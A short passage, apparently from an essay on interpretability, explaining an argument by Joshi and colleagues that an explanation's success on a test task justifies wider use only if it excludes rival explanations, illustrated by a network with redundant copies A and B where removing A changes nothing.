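It works less well when people want to use an explanation in new conditions. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task justifies wider use only if it rules out explanations that would succeed on the test and fail elsewhere. Suppose engineers want the network with two copies never to output 1. The explanation "only A matters" correctly predicts every normal output, so they remove A. The network's outputs don't change, because B is enough to produce them.
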